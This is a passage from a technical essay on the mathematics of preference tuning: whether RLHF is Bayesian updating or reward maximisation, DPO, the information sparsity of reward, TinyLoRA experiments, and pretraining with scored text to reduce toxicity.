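
$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model and $\beta=1$, the last factor is the odds that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$. If three out of four judges prefer $a$, the odds of the model producing $a$ rather than $b$ triple. A smaller $\beta$ has the effect of counting the same evidence more than once. InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$, which makes the factor $3^{50}$, as if fifty independent judgements had each favoured $a$ by 3 to 1.

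An answer that starts out a million times less likely than its rival needs a reward advantage of about $13.8\beta$ to become equally likely, since $\log 1{,}000{,}000\approx13.8$. With $\beta=1$, that requires nearly unanimous support from judges. With $\beta=0.02$, an advantage of 0.28 is enough, which corresponds to 57% of judges preferring the answer. The rule for combining prior and evidence is Bayesian, but the developer decides how much the evidence counts by choosing $\beta$, and a value as low as 0.02 lets a slim majority overturn almost anything the model learned about which answers are likely.

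### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues borrow a form of argument from neuropsychology. If one patient can speak but not read, and another can read but not speak, the two abilities are probably separate. In language models, they argue, maximising reward without the penalty leads to degeneration, while matching a target distribution without reinforcement learning works well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the matching, not the reward maximisation. On their account, the procedure counts as reinforcement learning only because developers include the penalty in the reward.

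Their main example of matching without reinforcement learning is Generative Distributional Control. It starts by writing down a target distribution and then minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence with its two arguments swapped. Ordinary next-token training has this form too, with human text as the target. To train on samples from the policy, the method uses the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

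where $P(y)$ is the target before division by $Z$. This looks like a policy gradient with $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ as the reward. But the average of that "reward" is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_yP(y)=Z$, whatever the policy does. There is nothing to maximise, yet the model still learns. Such targets can also express goals that no score for a single answer can, such as that half of all generated texts should mention women.

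Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, kept the reward model but dropped the reinforcement learning algorithm. Their method samples several answers (for example, 16), picks the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains the language model to imitate it, with a KL term to keep the model near its starting point. They compared this with RLHF on models of 7 billion parameters. In sweeps over training settings, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, while 85% of the SuperHF runs did. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF also earned a higher reward than RLHF on unseen prompts. GPT-4 rated the two methods about equally, and SuperHF took longer to train.

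These results show that PPO is unnecessary. They are weaker evidence against reward maximisation, because SuperHF still selects answers by reward, and the policy gradient is also a way of training a model to imitate its own better answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the same mathematics in the opposite way. It attributes the pressure to collapse to the average-reward objective, while the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. The double dissociation argument can't show that only the reward or only the penalty accounts for the success, because both are necessary. With the penalty alone, the optimum is the unchanged reference model, which wouldn't please anyone more than before.

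### Preference training without a reward model

The formula for the optimum has had a large practical effect through DPO, the method that Olmo 3's developers used on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

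Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is an implied score for each answer:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

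DPO puts this score into the reward model's loss, which for a single pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The language model now learns from the human comparisons directly and doesn't have to write any answers during training.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both scores are zero and the loss for every pair is 0.69. If $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the difference inside $\sigma$ is 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's, and is weighted more heavily when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

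"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports tests of DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In a controlled test on film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward.

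DPO strengthens the case that preference tuning doesn't need reinforcement learning, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model matches $\pi^*$. If each pair appears only once in the data, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows. The model would settle at the Bayesian optimum only if the data reflected how often people prefer each answer, and in practice the developer stops training partway.

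The algebra also shows a weakness in the Bayesian view. Any tuned model that gives every answer a nonzero probability is the exact optimum for a reward equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. This is true even if the "tuned" model is just the base model with random noise added to its parameters. Calling a tuned model a Bayesian update of its predecessor is therefore informative only if the reward is defined independently of the tuned model, for example by the reward model that the developer actually used.

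### How few token choices change

If tuning only updates the text predictor, a base model and its tuned version should mostly predict the same tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the query and the chat model's answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time.

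Most of the other tokens were stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". The tokens that stated facts were largely the base model's top choices. In one example, these included the name "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length. The models disagreed most in the first few tokens and less after that. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, but their tuned versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so just one pair is evidence about RLHF.

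Lin and colleagues also got good answers from base models without any tuning, using a prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in the right style. On their tests, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. This is some of the best evidence for the Bayesian view, because a prompt doesn't change the parameters and the base model literally conditions on it.

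The token counts are less decisive than they look. A 200-token answer contains about 16 tokens that the base model ranked fourth or lower, and a few words can change the rest of the answer. The base model was also predicting from text the chat model had already written, so after an opening like "Thank you for asking! The", it only had to continue. And two models can rank the same token first even when one of them gives the alternatives almost no probability, which is the narrowing that Li and colleagues measured.

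Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it only which formats to use with people. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis lacks precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Its supporters cite tuning on few examples, tuning of few parameters and clever prompts as evidence, but it isn't clear that these all show the same thing.

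*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, later measured changes in the whole next-token distribution, though with verifiable rewards in place of human feedback. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained on mathematics. The distribution had barely changed at more than 98% of positions in one version and at more than 83% in the other, which was trained without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions.

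The team then swapped tokens between models. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's text gradually recovered the gain in accuracy. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's text brought accuracy back down to the base model's level. At the positions that changed, probability mostly moved between tokens that were already likely under the base model. This pattern fits the Bayesian view, but it also fits an agent that uses what it knows about text and intervenes only at important decision points.

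*Rebellious Student* (2026) describes an algorithm for mathematical reasoning that made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the top choice more than ten times as often as the other methods in the comparison did. The formula permits such a jump, because a token at 0.001 needs an advantage of only about $6.9\beta$ to match one with a probability near 1. But the result does count against the looser claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the base model would readily write.

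### Whether training reaches the optimum

The derivation describes the best possible policy, but training may end somewhere else. The KL formula gives only a small penalty to a policy that drops half of the optimum's answers, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Its divergence from the optimum is $\log2$, or 0.69. With $\beta=0.02$, it loses 0.014 points of reward, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide. *ARMOR* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty discourages a policy from writing answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but not from abandoning good answers that the reference model would have given. In its experiments with ordinary penalties, models collapsed onto a few "shortcut" ways of reasoning.

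Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines the case where an answer is either right or wrong. The theory is most attractive in this case because, as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on correctness. The wrong answers are filtered out and the right ones keep their relative probabilities, so the optimum doesn't collapse onto one answer.

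Dymetman, who co-wrote the proof with Korbak, defends the distribution-matching view but says real training may miss this target, because the network may be unable to represent it or the training algorithm may not find it. He illustrates the first problem with a toy model that writes three symbols, each a 0, 1 or 2. An answer is right if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible answers. The model sees only the previous symbol, so it can't see the first symbol when it writes the third. With $\beta=0.2$, training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can get right by copying the previous symbol. With $\beta=0.1$, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered reference model would give about half its probability to the six right answers other than 000, 111 and 222.

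The same toy model could have come much closer to the target, but optimising the penalised reward led it away, because at small $\beta$ any gain in correctness outweighs a loss of variety. Dymetman also found collapse in a larger model that could represent the target. He presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the Bayesian optimum has a higher chance of success than the reference model on every prompt that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It therefore also has a higher chance of at least one success in many attempts. Yet Dymetman cites several studies in which training improved the success rate of single attempts while success over many attempts got worse, sometimes falling below the base model's. Those models can't have reached the Bayesian optimum. They hadn't reached the maximum reward either,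 since a model that had would be right every time.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) respond by training directly to match the filtered model, using a choice of divergences that penalize lost answers more or less heavily. On a benchmark of machine-checked proofs, their method covered more problems than any earlier method in the comparison. This supports designing training as distribution matching, but implies that standard reinforcement learning matches the distribution poorly.

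### Training without the penalty

Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty. According to Dymetman, the usual justification is that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), for example, a much larger penalty delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. When $\beta$ is zero, the objective no longer includes the reference model, and the formula for the Bayesian update doesn't apply.

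The models nevertheless stay fairly close to where they started. The Qwen team's version without a penalty had barely changed at most positions, and Olmo 3's RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety. Starting from the original model, making small updates and training for a limited number of steps may be enough to preserve much of it. If so, the Bayesian formula doesn't explain the result, even when the result looks like a modest update.

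Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$ and doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The formula does yield such a curve in the special case where the scores of the reference model's answers are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is $s$, the optimum for each $\beta$ gains $s^2/\beta$ in reward at a divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. But this compares optima for different values of $\beta$, whereas a training run has a single $\beta$ and passes through policies that the formula doesn't describe.

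### Telling the two views apart

At a very small $\beta$, a Bayesian updater and a reward maximiser behave alike, so neither fewer token changes nor lower variety can distinguish them. The most direct test needs the reference model, the tuned model and the reward model that trained it. It plots the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ against the reward for many answers to one prompt. If the Bayesian view is right, the points should fall on a straight line with slope $1/\beta$, and answers with equal rewards should keep their old odds. For example, if the reference model used "Kind regards" and "Best wishes" in a ratio of 60 to 40 and judges liked them equally, the tuned model should keep that ratio, whereas a reward maximiser need not.

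Another test would be to train two different reference models on the same reward. If RLHF is Bayesian updating, each tuned model should keep its reference model's relative odds between answers with equal reward, so the two should still differ as before. If they instead converged on the same few answers, that would favour the maximiser view.

Blocking a model's most frequent answer would also help distinguish an updater from a maximiser. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$, an updater that can't use C should rescale the remaining probabilities, giving A 56% of the time and B 44%, while a maximiser should switch to B every time. With $\beta=0.1$, the updater would also choose B more than 99.9% of the time, so the experiment is useful only with a penalty much stronger than InstructGPT's.

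## The view that reward is too sparse to replace prediction

RLHF starts from a model that already predicts text well, whether it creates a reward maximiser or only updates a text predictor. On a third view, RLHF has to start from such a model because reward provides too little information to build one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues along these lines in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. He mainly has verifiable rewards in mind, but the argument also applies to human feedback.

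### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, which is 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. In next-token prediction, the model receives the token that a person wrote, which carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model had given to that token.

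Suppose instead that the model guesses the token and learns only whether the guess was right. It passes with probability $p$, which carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, and fails with probability $1-p$, which carries $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
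| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the first row, where seeing the correct token provides about 92,000 times as much information as learning whether a guess was right. Nearly every guess is wrong, and a failure that was almost certain provides almost no information.

Seeing the right answer can never be less informative than having a guess marked, because anyone who knows the answer can mark the guess. The two formulas give a higher figure for reward when the model's probability for the right answer is above 50%, but they measure different things. At 90%, they give 0.15 bits for seeing the answer and 0.47 for pass or fail. The first figure is the surprise of one particular answer, and the second is an average over outcomes. If a model gives one token a 90% chance and another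 10%, seeing the right one also gives it 0.47 bits on average.

A model may also spend most of its training at low pass rates. If every tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing, as the usual scaling trends suggest, a model that improves from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to near certainty spends four-fifths of its training below 10%. Its updates are also erratic at these low rates, because most batches contain no success and an occasional success changes the parameters a lot.

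However, not all surprise is useful information. Of the 19 bits in the sentence about the kettle, 10 come from the unguessable word "kettle". Late in pretraining, after the model has learned most of what is predictable, much of the remaining surprise comes from similarly unguessable words.

### A single result for a long answer

The discussion so far has assumed an answer one token long. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before a program checks the result, and Ord compares the two kinds of training per token.

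A vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens limits the information in each token of text to about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once a model has learned how common each token is, and Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity by the number of tokens in its training data. His rough figures of a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens also give about 3 bits per token.

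For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from the length of DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The answers averaged about 12,000 tokens in the first version of the model and 23,000 in the May 2025 version. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, so one result per 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens for a research engineering task that takes a person an hour and a half, which would lower the limit to 0.000001 bits per token.

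Ord concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining. The range roughly matches the length of the answers, which run from a thousand to a million tokens and each provide a single bit. If each token of text provided 3 bits, the ratios would be 3,000 and 3 million. He expects the gap to widen as developers train models on longer tasks.

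Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may learn less from either source. Knowing whether a task succeeded is also more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A graded score would raise the ceiling. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post on the debate, quotes two researchers who object to the calculation. Susan Zhang argues that the one-bit limit comes from giving the whole answer a single pass-or-fail result, and that rewarding individual tokens would remove it. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a bit confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the parameters more than a bit confirming a common one. He is right that the rare success carries more information, about 20 bits, but the model needs a million attempts on average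 to find it, which works out to about 0.00002 bits per attempt.

### Human feedback in bits

InstructGPT's reward model gave every answer a graded score, so the pass-or-fail limit doesn't apply directly to the reinforcement learning that followed. But these scores add no new human judgement. The reward model learned what these particular contractors wanted only from their rankings, which contain a limited amount of information.

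Without ties, four answers can stand in $4!=24$ different orders and nine answers in $9!=362{,}880$. A ranking therefore holds at most $\log_2 24=4.6$ bits for four answers and 18.5 bits for nine. Over the 33,207 prompts in the training set, this gives

$$33{,}207\times4.6\approx150{,}000\text{ bits}\qquad\text{to}\qquad33{,}207\times18.5\approx610{,}000\text{ bits}$$

Even the larger figure is only about 77 kilobytes.

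Counting pairs would overstate how much information the rankings contain. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but if A beats B and B beats C, the comparison of A with C adds nothing. Because of this redundancy, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. It stopped overfitting once they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

At 3 bits per token, the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on hold about 900 billion bits, between 1.5 and 6 million times as much as the rankings. The rankings hold as much information as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens of text, or roughly one book. Even the contractors' written demonstrations, at about half a million tokens, probably contained more raw information than their rankings. These estimates for the rankings are also upper limits, and the true figure is lower because some of what the rankings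 record is disagreement between judges.

OpenAI could have trained its reward model on more of its contractors' feedback. The model's loss uses only the order in which they ranked the answers, but they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and responded to up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. In theory, these extra labels provide almost 14 bits per answer, though they provide much less in practice because several of the problems were rare.

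So little data could train a useful reward model mainly because OpenAI built the model from a version of GPT-3, which had already been trained on a great deal of text about what people like and dislike. The rankings therefore didn't have to teach it what rudeness or a factual error looks like, only which of the differences it could detect mattered to the contractors.

Reward models also predicted the choices of people whose data they had not been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

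### Few bits about the right thing

In practice, reinforcement learning works much better than the count of bits suggests. It can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Ten updates are sometimes enough for a clear gain, which is not true of pretraining.

Defenders of reinforcement learning explain this by the kind of information each method provides. Next-token prediction provides information about everything in the text, including names and phrasing that don't affect whether an answer is correct. Reward provides information only about success, which is what the developer wants, provided that the reward measures it properly. On this account, pretraining contains the information needed for the task, but it is mixed with so much else that little of it has any effect.

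The defenders add that training a model on its own successful answers usually works less well than a policy gradient, even though it provides a target for every token. If bits per token determined which method is better, they argue, training on successful answers should work much better. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is which answers passed. The policy gradient has that information too, and it can also learn from the failed answers, which the other method discards.

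### Training thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this reply experimentally in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. If a reward carries few bits and most of them are relevant, a model should be able to store what it learns from reward in very little space. Learning from written solutions should take more space, because the model has no way to separate the features that matter from the rest and has to store them all.

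Their explanation is that sampling separates the choices that affect success from those that don't. Suppose that answers which check their arithmetic succeed more often, while the choice between "so" and "therefore" makes no difference. Over many sampled answers, the updates towards checking add up, while the updates towards and away from "therefore" cancel out. In a single written solution, the checking and the word choice are both part of the text to imitate.

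The experiment builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. The AI company Thinking Machines gives the motivation in *LoRA Without Regret*: it seems wasteful to use a terabit of parameters to store what a model learns from a megabit or gigabit of data. InstructGPT's rankings come to less than a megabit. Yet even the smallest ordinary version of LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion. Morris and colleagues designed a smaller one, TinyLoRA, which changes a frozen matrix of parameters $W$ to

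$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the directions in which $W$ has the most effect, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$. All the layers can share these numbers, so the whole update can have as few as one parameter.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for the exact answer in one set of runs, and supervised fine-tuning on solutions in the other. With 13 trained parameters, the model solved 91% of the test problems after reinforcement learning and 83% after fine-tuning. With 120, it solved 95% and 84%. Fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

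Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The training run sampled four answers to each problem and went through the problems three times, so it produced about 90,000 rewards, which carried at most 90,000 bits of information. The model could store at most 208 bits of that information in the parameters.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because the paper gives two starting scores for the same model. The text gives 76%, but a table with baselines from earlier work gives 88.2%. With the higher starting score, the gain from training 13 parameters would be about 3 points. The results from training on harder problems are more convincing. The table shows the model's scores after reinforcement learning on the hardest level of another set of math problems.

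| Parameters trained | GSM8K | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| all 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters raised the average score on the six tests by about two-thirds as much as training the whole model did, and training 196 raised it by 87% as much.

Other models were harder to improve with such small updates. Llama 3 models needed to update about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They tested only mathematics, and they note that fine-tuning might behave differently on solutions the model itself had generated. They suggest that the model already had the ability to solve the problems and had to change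 only its style, for example by writing longer answers. If so, the experiment shows that bringing out an existing ability can take very little information, but it doesn't measure how much is needed to create a new one.

### Cost and slope

Some critics object to a further inference from Ord's figures, that reinforcement learning must also improve more slowly as developers spend more on it. Suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing used, $C$, as $a+b\log C$. If reward provides only $1/k$ as much information for the same computing, performance becomes

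$$a+b\log\frac{C}{k}=(a-b\log k)+b\log C$$

The whole curve is lower, but its slope is still $b$. As long as the factor stays constant, each further tenfold increase in computing brings the same benefit as before, even if the factor is a million.

It may not stay constant. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a companion to R1, by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Its answers grew at a roughly steady rate, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 training steps. If the length of answers rises in proportion to the number of steps $n$, total computing $C$ rises with $n^2$, so a hundredfold increase in computing allows only ten times as many steps. Performance that rises as $b\log n$ then rises as $\tfrac{b}{2}\log C$, which has half the slope. Information per answer also falls as the pass rate approaches 100%. Developers can partly counter both effects by limiting the length of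 answers and choosing harder problems as the model improves.

### Why reward works after prediction

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that a model learns extremely slowly from prediction alone, but can finish learning with a short period of reinforcement learning afterwards. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the model has to give their product. Short training examples contain only the input and the answer, while long ones also contain the running products. For the input $-1,+1,-1,-1,+1$, the long answer is $-1,-1,+1,-1,-1$ and the short answer is the final $-1$.

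The long form is easy to learn because each step is one multiplication. Theorists believe that the number of examples needed to learn to give the product in one step grows exponentially with $d$. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on lists of 50 numbers, with long answers in only a quarter of the examples. After about ten million examples, a model that always chose its most probable token still did no better than a coin toss. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% very quickly.

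The mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Let $q$ be the share of long examples in the data. A well-calibrated predictor writes the long form with probability $q$ and gets it right. The rest of the time it guesses, and half its guesses are right. The share of long answers among those that earn a reward is therefore

$$\frac{q}{q+\frac{1-q}{2}}=\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

Training on the rewarded answers makes this the new value of $q$, so the odds of the long form double every round. The share rises from 1% to 24% after five rounds and 39% after six.

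A model that always picks its most probable token succeeds once the share $q$ of long examples passes one third. After the first symbol of an answer, the model continues with probability $2q/(1+q)$ and stops with probability $(1-q)/(1+q)$, so continuing is more probable when $q$ is greater than $1/3$. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in their experiments and proved it for a simplified model made of linear predictors. They also proved that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $(1-q)/q$. The long examples can be rare, as long as their share doesn't shrink exponentially as the lists get longer.

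This task is an easy test of sparse reward because random guesses are right half the time, so each result gives close to one bit of information. Multiplication is a harder test, since a random guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in ten billion attempts. Here too, models that had seen the working in only 10% or 25% of their training examples went from almost no correct answers to almost all correct during reinforcement learning. But with seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of the examples, none of the three pretraining runs learned to write out the working, so reinforcement learning had no such answers to reinforce. Reinforcement learning could also fail on the first task if it started too early in pretraining.

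The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, leaving the reasoning in only 5% of the solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with all the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap, even when it started after a single pass through the data, and then raised accuracy further. By the end the model's answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, so it was probably also drawing on its original pretraining.

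These results explain how a few rewards can cause a sudden improvement. The model learns how to multiply from the text, and the rewards teach it which of two known ways of answering to use, which takes much less information. The theory assumes that correct long examples exist in the pretraining data, so it can't explain how a model would discover a method that nobody had written down.

### Learning from scratch and adjusting a trained model

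The information limit follows from counting. If the starting model, the prompts and the random numbers used for sampling are fixed, and the rest of the training depends only on $N$ pass-or-fail results, then training can end in at most $2^N$ different models, because the results can form at most $2^N$ patterns.

This is a severe limit for a model that starts with random parameters. Suppose it has to learn a person's date of birth within a given century. There are about 36,500 possible dates, so it needs at least 16 pass-or-fail results, even with perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. If it can only guess dates, it needs about 18,000 attempts on average, whereas a biography gives the date in one sentence. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) treats the general case. With only a checker and no related tasks to learn from, a solver can succeed only if the right answer is on its list of guesses.

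Knowing a language requires knowing a vast number of such arbitrary facts, including what each word means. To supply a thousandth of the information in GPT-3's training text, contractors would have to rank nine answers to each of about 49 million prompts, nearly 1,500 times the number of prompts InstructGPT used. At first they would also have nothing sensible to rank, since five tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would form the kettle sentence about three times in $10^{24}$ attempts.

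Reinforcement learning from scratch has worked in games. A Go program that plays against itself wins about half its games, so each result provides nearly one bit of information, and the program needs only more computing to play more games. Human language has no rules like those of Go that could score unlimited attempts. A reward model can score them, but OpenAI built its reward model from a text predictor. A developer who trained the policy without prediction but kept such a reward model would still depend on prediction.

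We can conclude much less from the limit when a model has already learned from text. The limit restricts how many different models training can produce, but not how much they differ. One bit is enough to choose between a model that answers in English and one that answers in French, and that choice changes nearly every token. So the limit is consistent with InstructGPT's large gain in human preference from less than a megabit of rankings, and it doesn't imply that reinforcement learning makes only superficial changes.

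Ord thinks the shortage of information will limit how broadly models improve. He points out that DeepMind's systems quickly became superhuman at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Next-token prediction covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind, so a better base model tends to be better at many things. He expects reinforcement learning to bring large gains on the tasks that developers choose and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. The experiments with TinyLoRA can't test this, because they used only mathematics for both training and testing. A proper test would give one copy of a model further pretraining and another copy reinforcement learning until both had improved equally on the chosen task, then compare their gains in unrelated subjects.

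The limit applies when a model writes an answer and receives a single reward for it. If a developer instead computes a reward at every token of existing human text, the text supplies the information, as it does in next-token prediction. Sparsity is then no longer a reason to keep reward out of pretraining.

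## The view that reward belongs in pretraining

Putting reward into pretraining needs a good reason, because next-token prediction is efficient and works well. Advocates offer two reasons. First, a model that learns from everything people write also learns their insults, falsehoods and bad code, which later training has to suppress. Second, most text records conclusions without the thinking behind them, so a model that only imitates text may not learn to reason.

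### Scoring the training text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested whether it is better for a model to learn good behavior from the start than to unlearn bad behavior later. They point out that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and that larger models are more so. But removing all the bad text leaves a model less to learn from and can make it less robust and more biased. They therefore looked for ways to keep the bad text while teaching the model not to imitate it.

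Their method starts with an automatic scorer that gives a reward $R$ to every sentence or line of code. To reduce offensive language, they used a classifier trained on labelled online comments. To protect privacy, they used a detector for personal details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. To improve code, they used a program that counts violations of Python's style guide. Only the classifier was trained on people's opinions of text, so the "human preferences" in the title are mostly indirect.

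The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use the scores.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Discards low-scoring documents and repeats the others | Much less bad output, but the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks |
| Conditional training | Labels each segment as good or bad | Best overall balance |
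| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of each token in a bad segment | Large gain on offensive language, small gains on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives bad segments less weight | Small gains and a clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives segments less weight if they score below expectation | Small gains and a clear loss of ability |

Conditional training inserts a marker before each segment, meaning "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model then learns to predict the whole sequence, markers included:

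$$\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(c_i,s_i\mid c_1,s_1,\dots,c_{i-1},s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is a segment and $c_i$ is its marker. When someone uses the finished model, the developer starts the text with the "good" marker.

Suppose 10% of the training sentences about a neighbour are insulting, and the scorer catches every insult. An ordinary model writes insults 10% of the time. A model with conditional training almost never writes them after a "good" marker and almost always does after a "bad" one. It learns from the same insults as the ordinary model, and its predictions averaged over both markers still match the original text. This applies the Bayesian view of tuning, since the model learns the probability of a text given that it is good.

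Reward-weighted regression is just as closely related to that view. It multiplies each segment's next-token objective by $e^{R/\beta}$, the same factor that turns a reference model into the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In theory it should produce a similarly reweighted distribution, but in these experiments it barely reduced the bad output.

All the models had GPT-2's architecture with 124 million parameters, started from random weights and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. The model slightly outperformed an ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage, but it was worse at programming problems.

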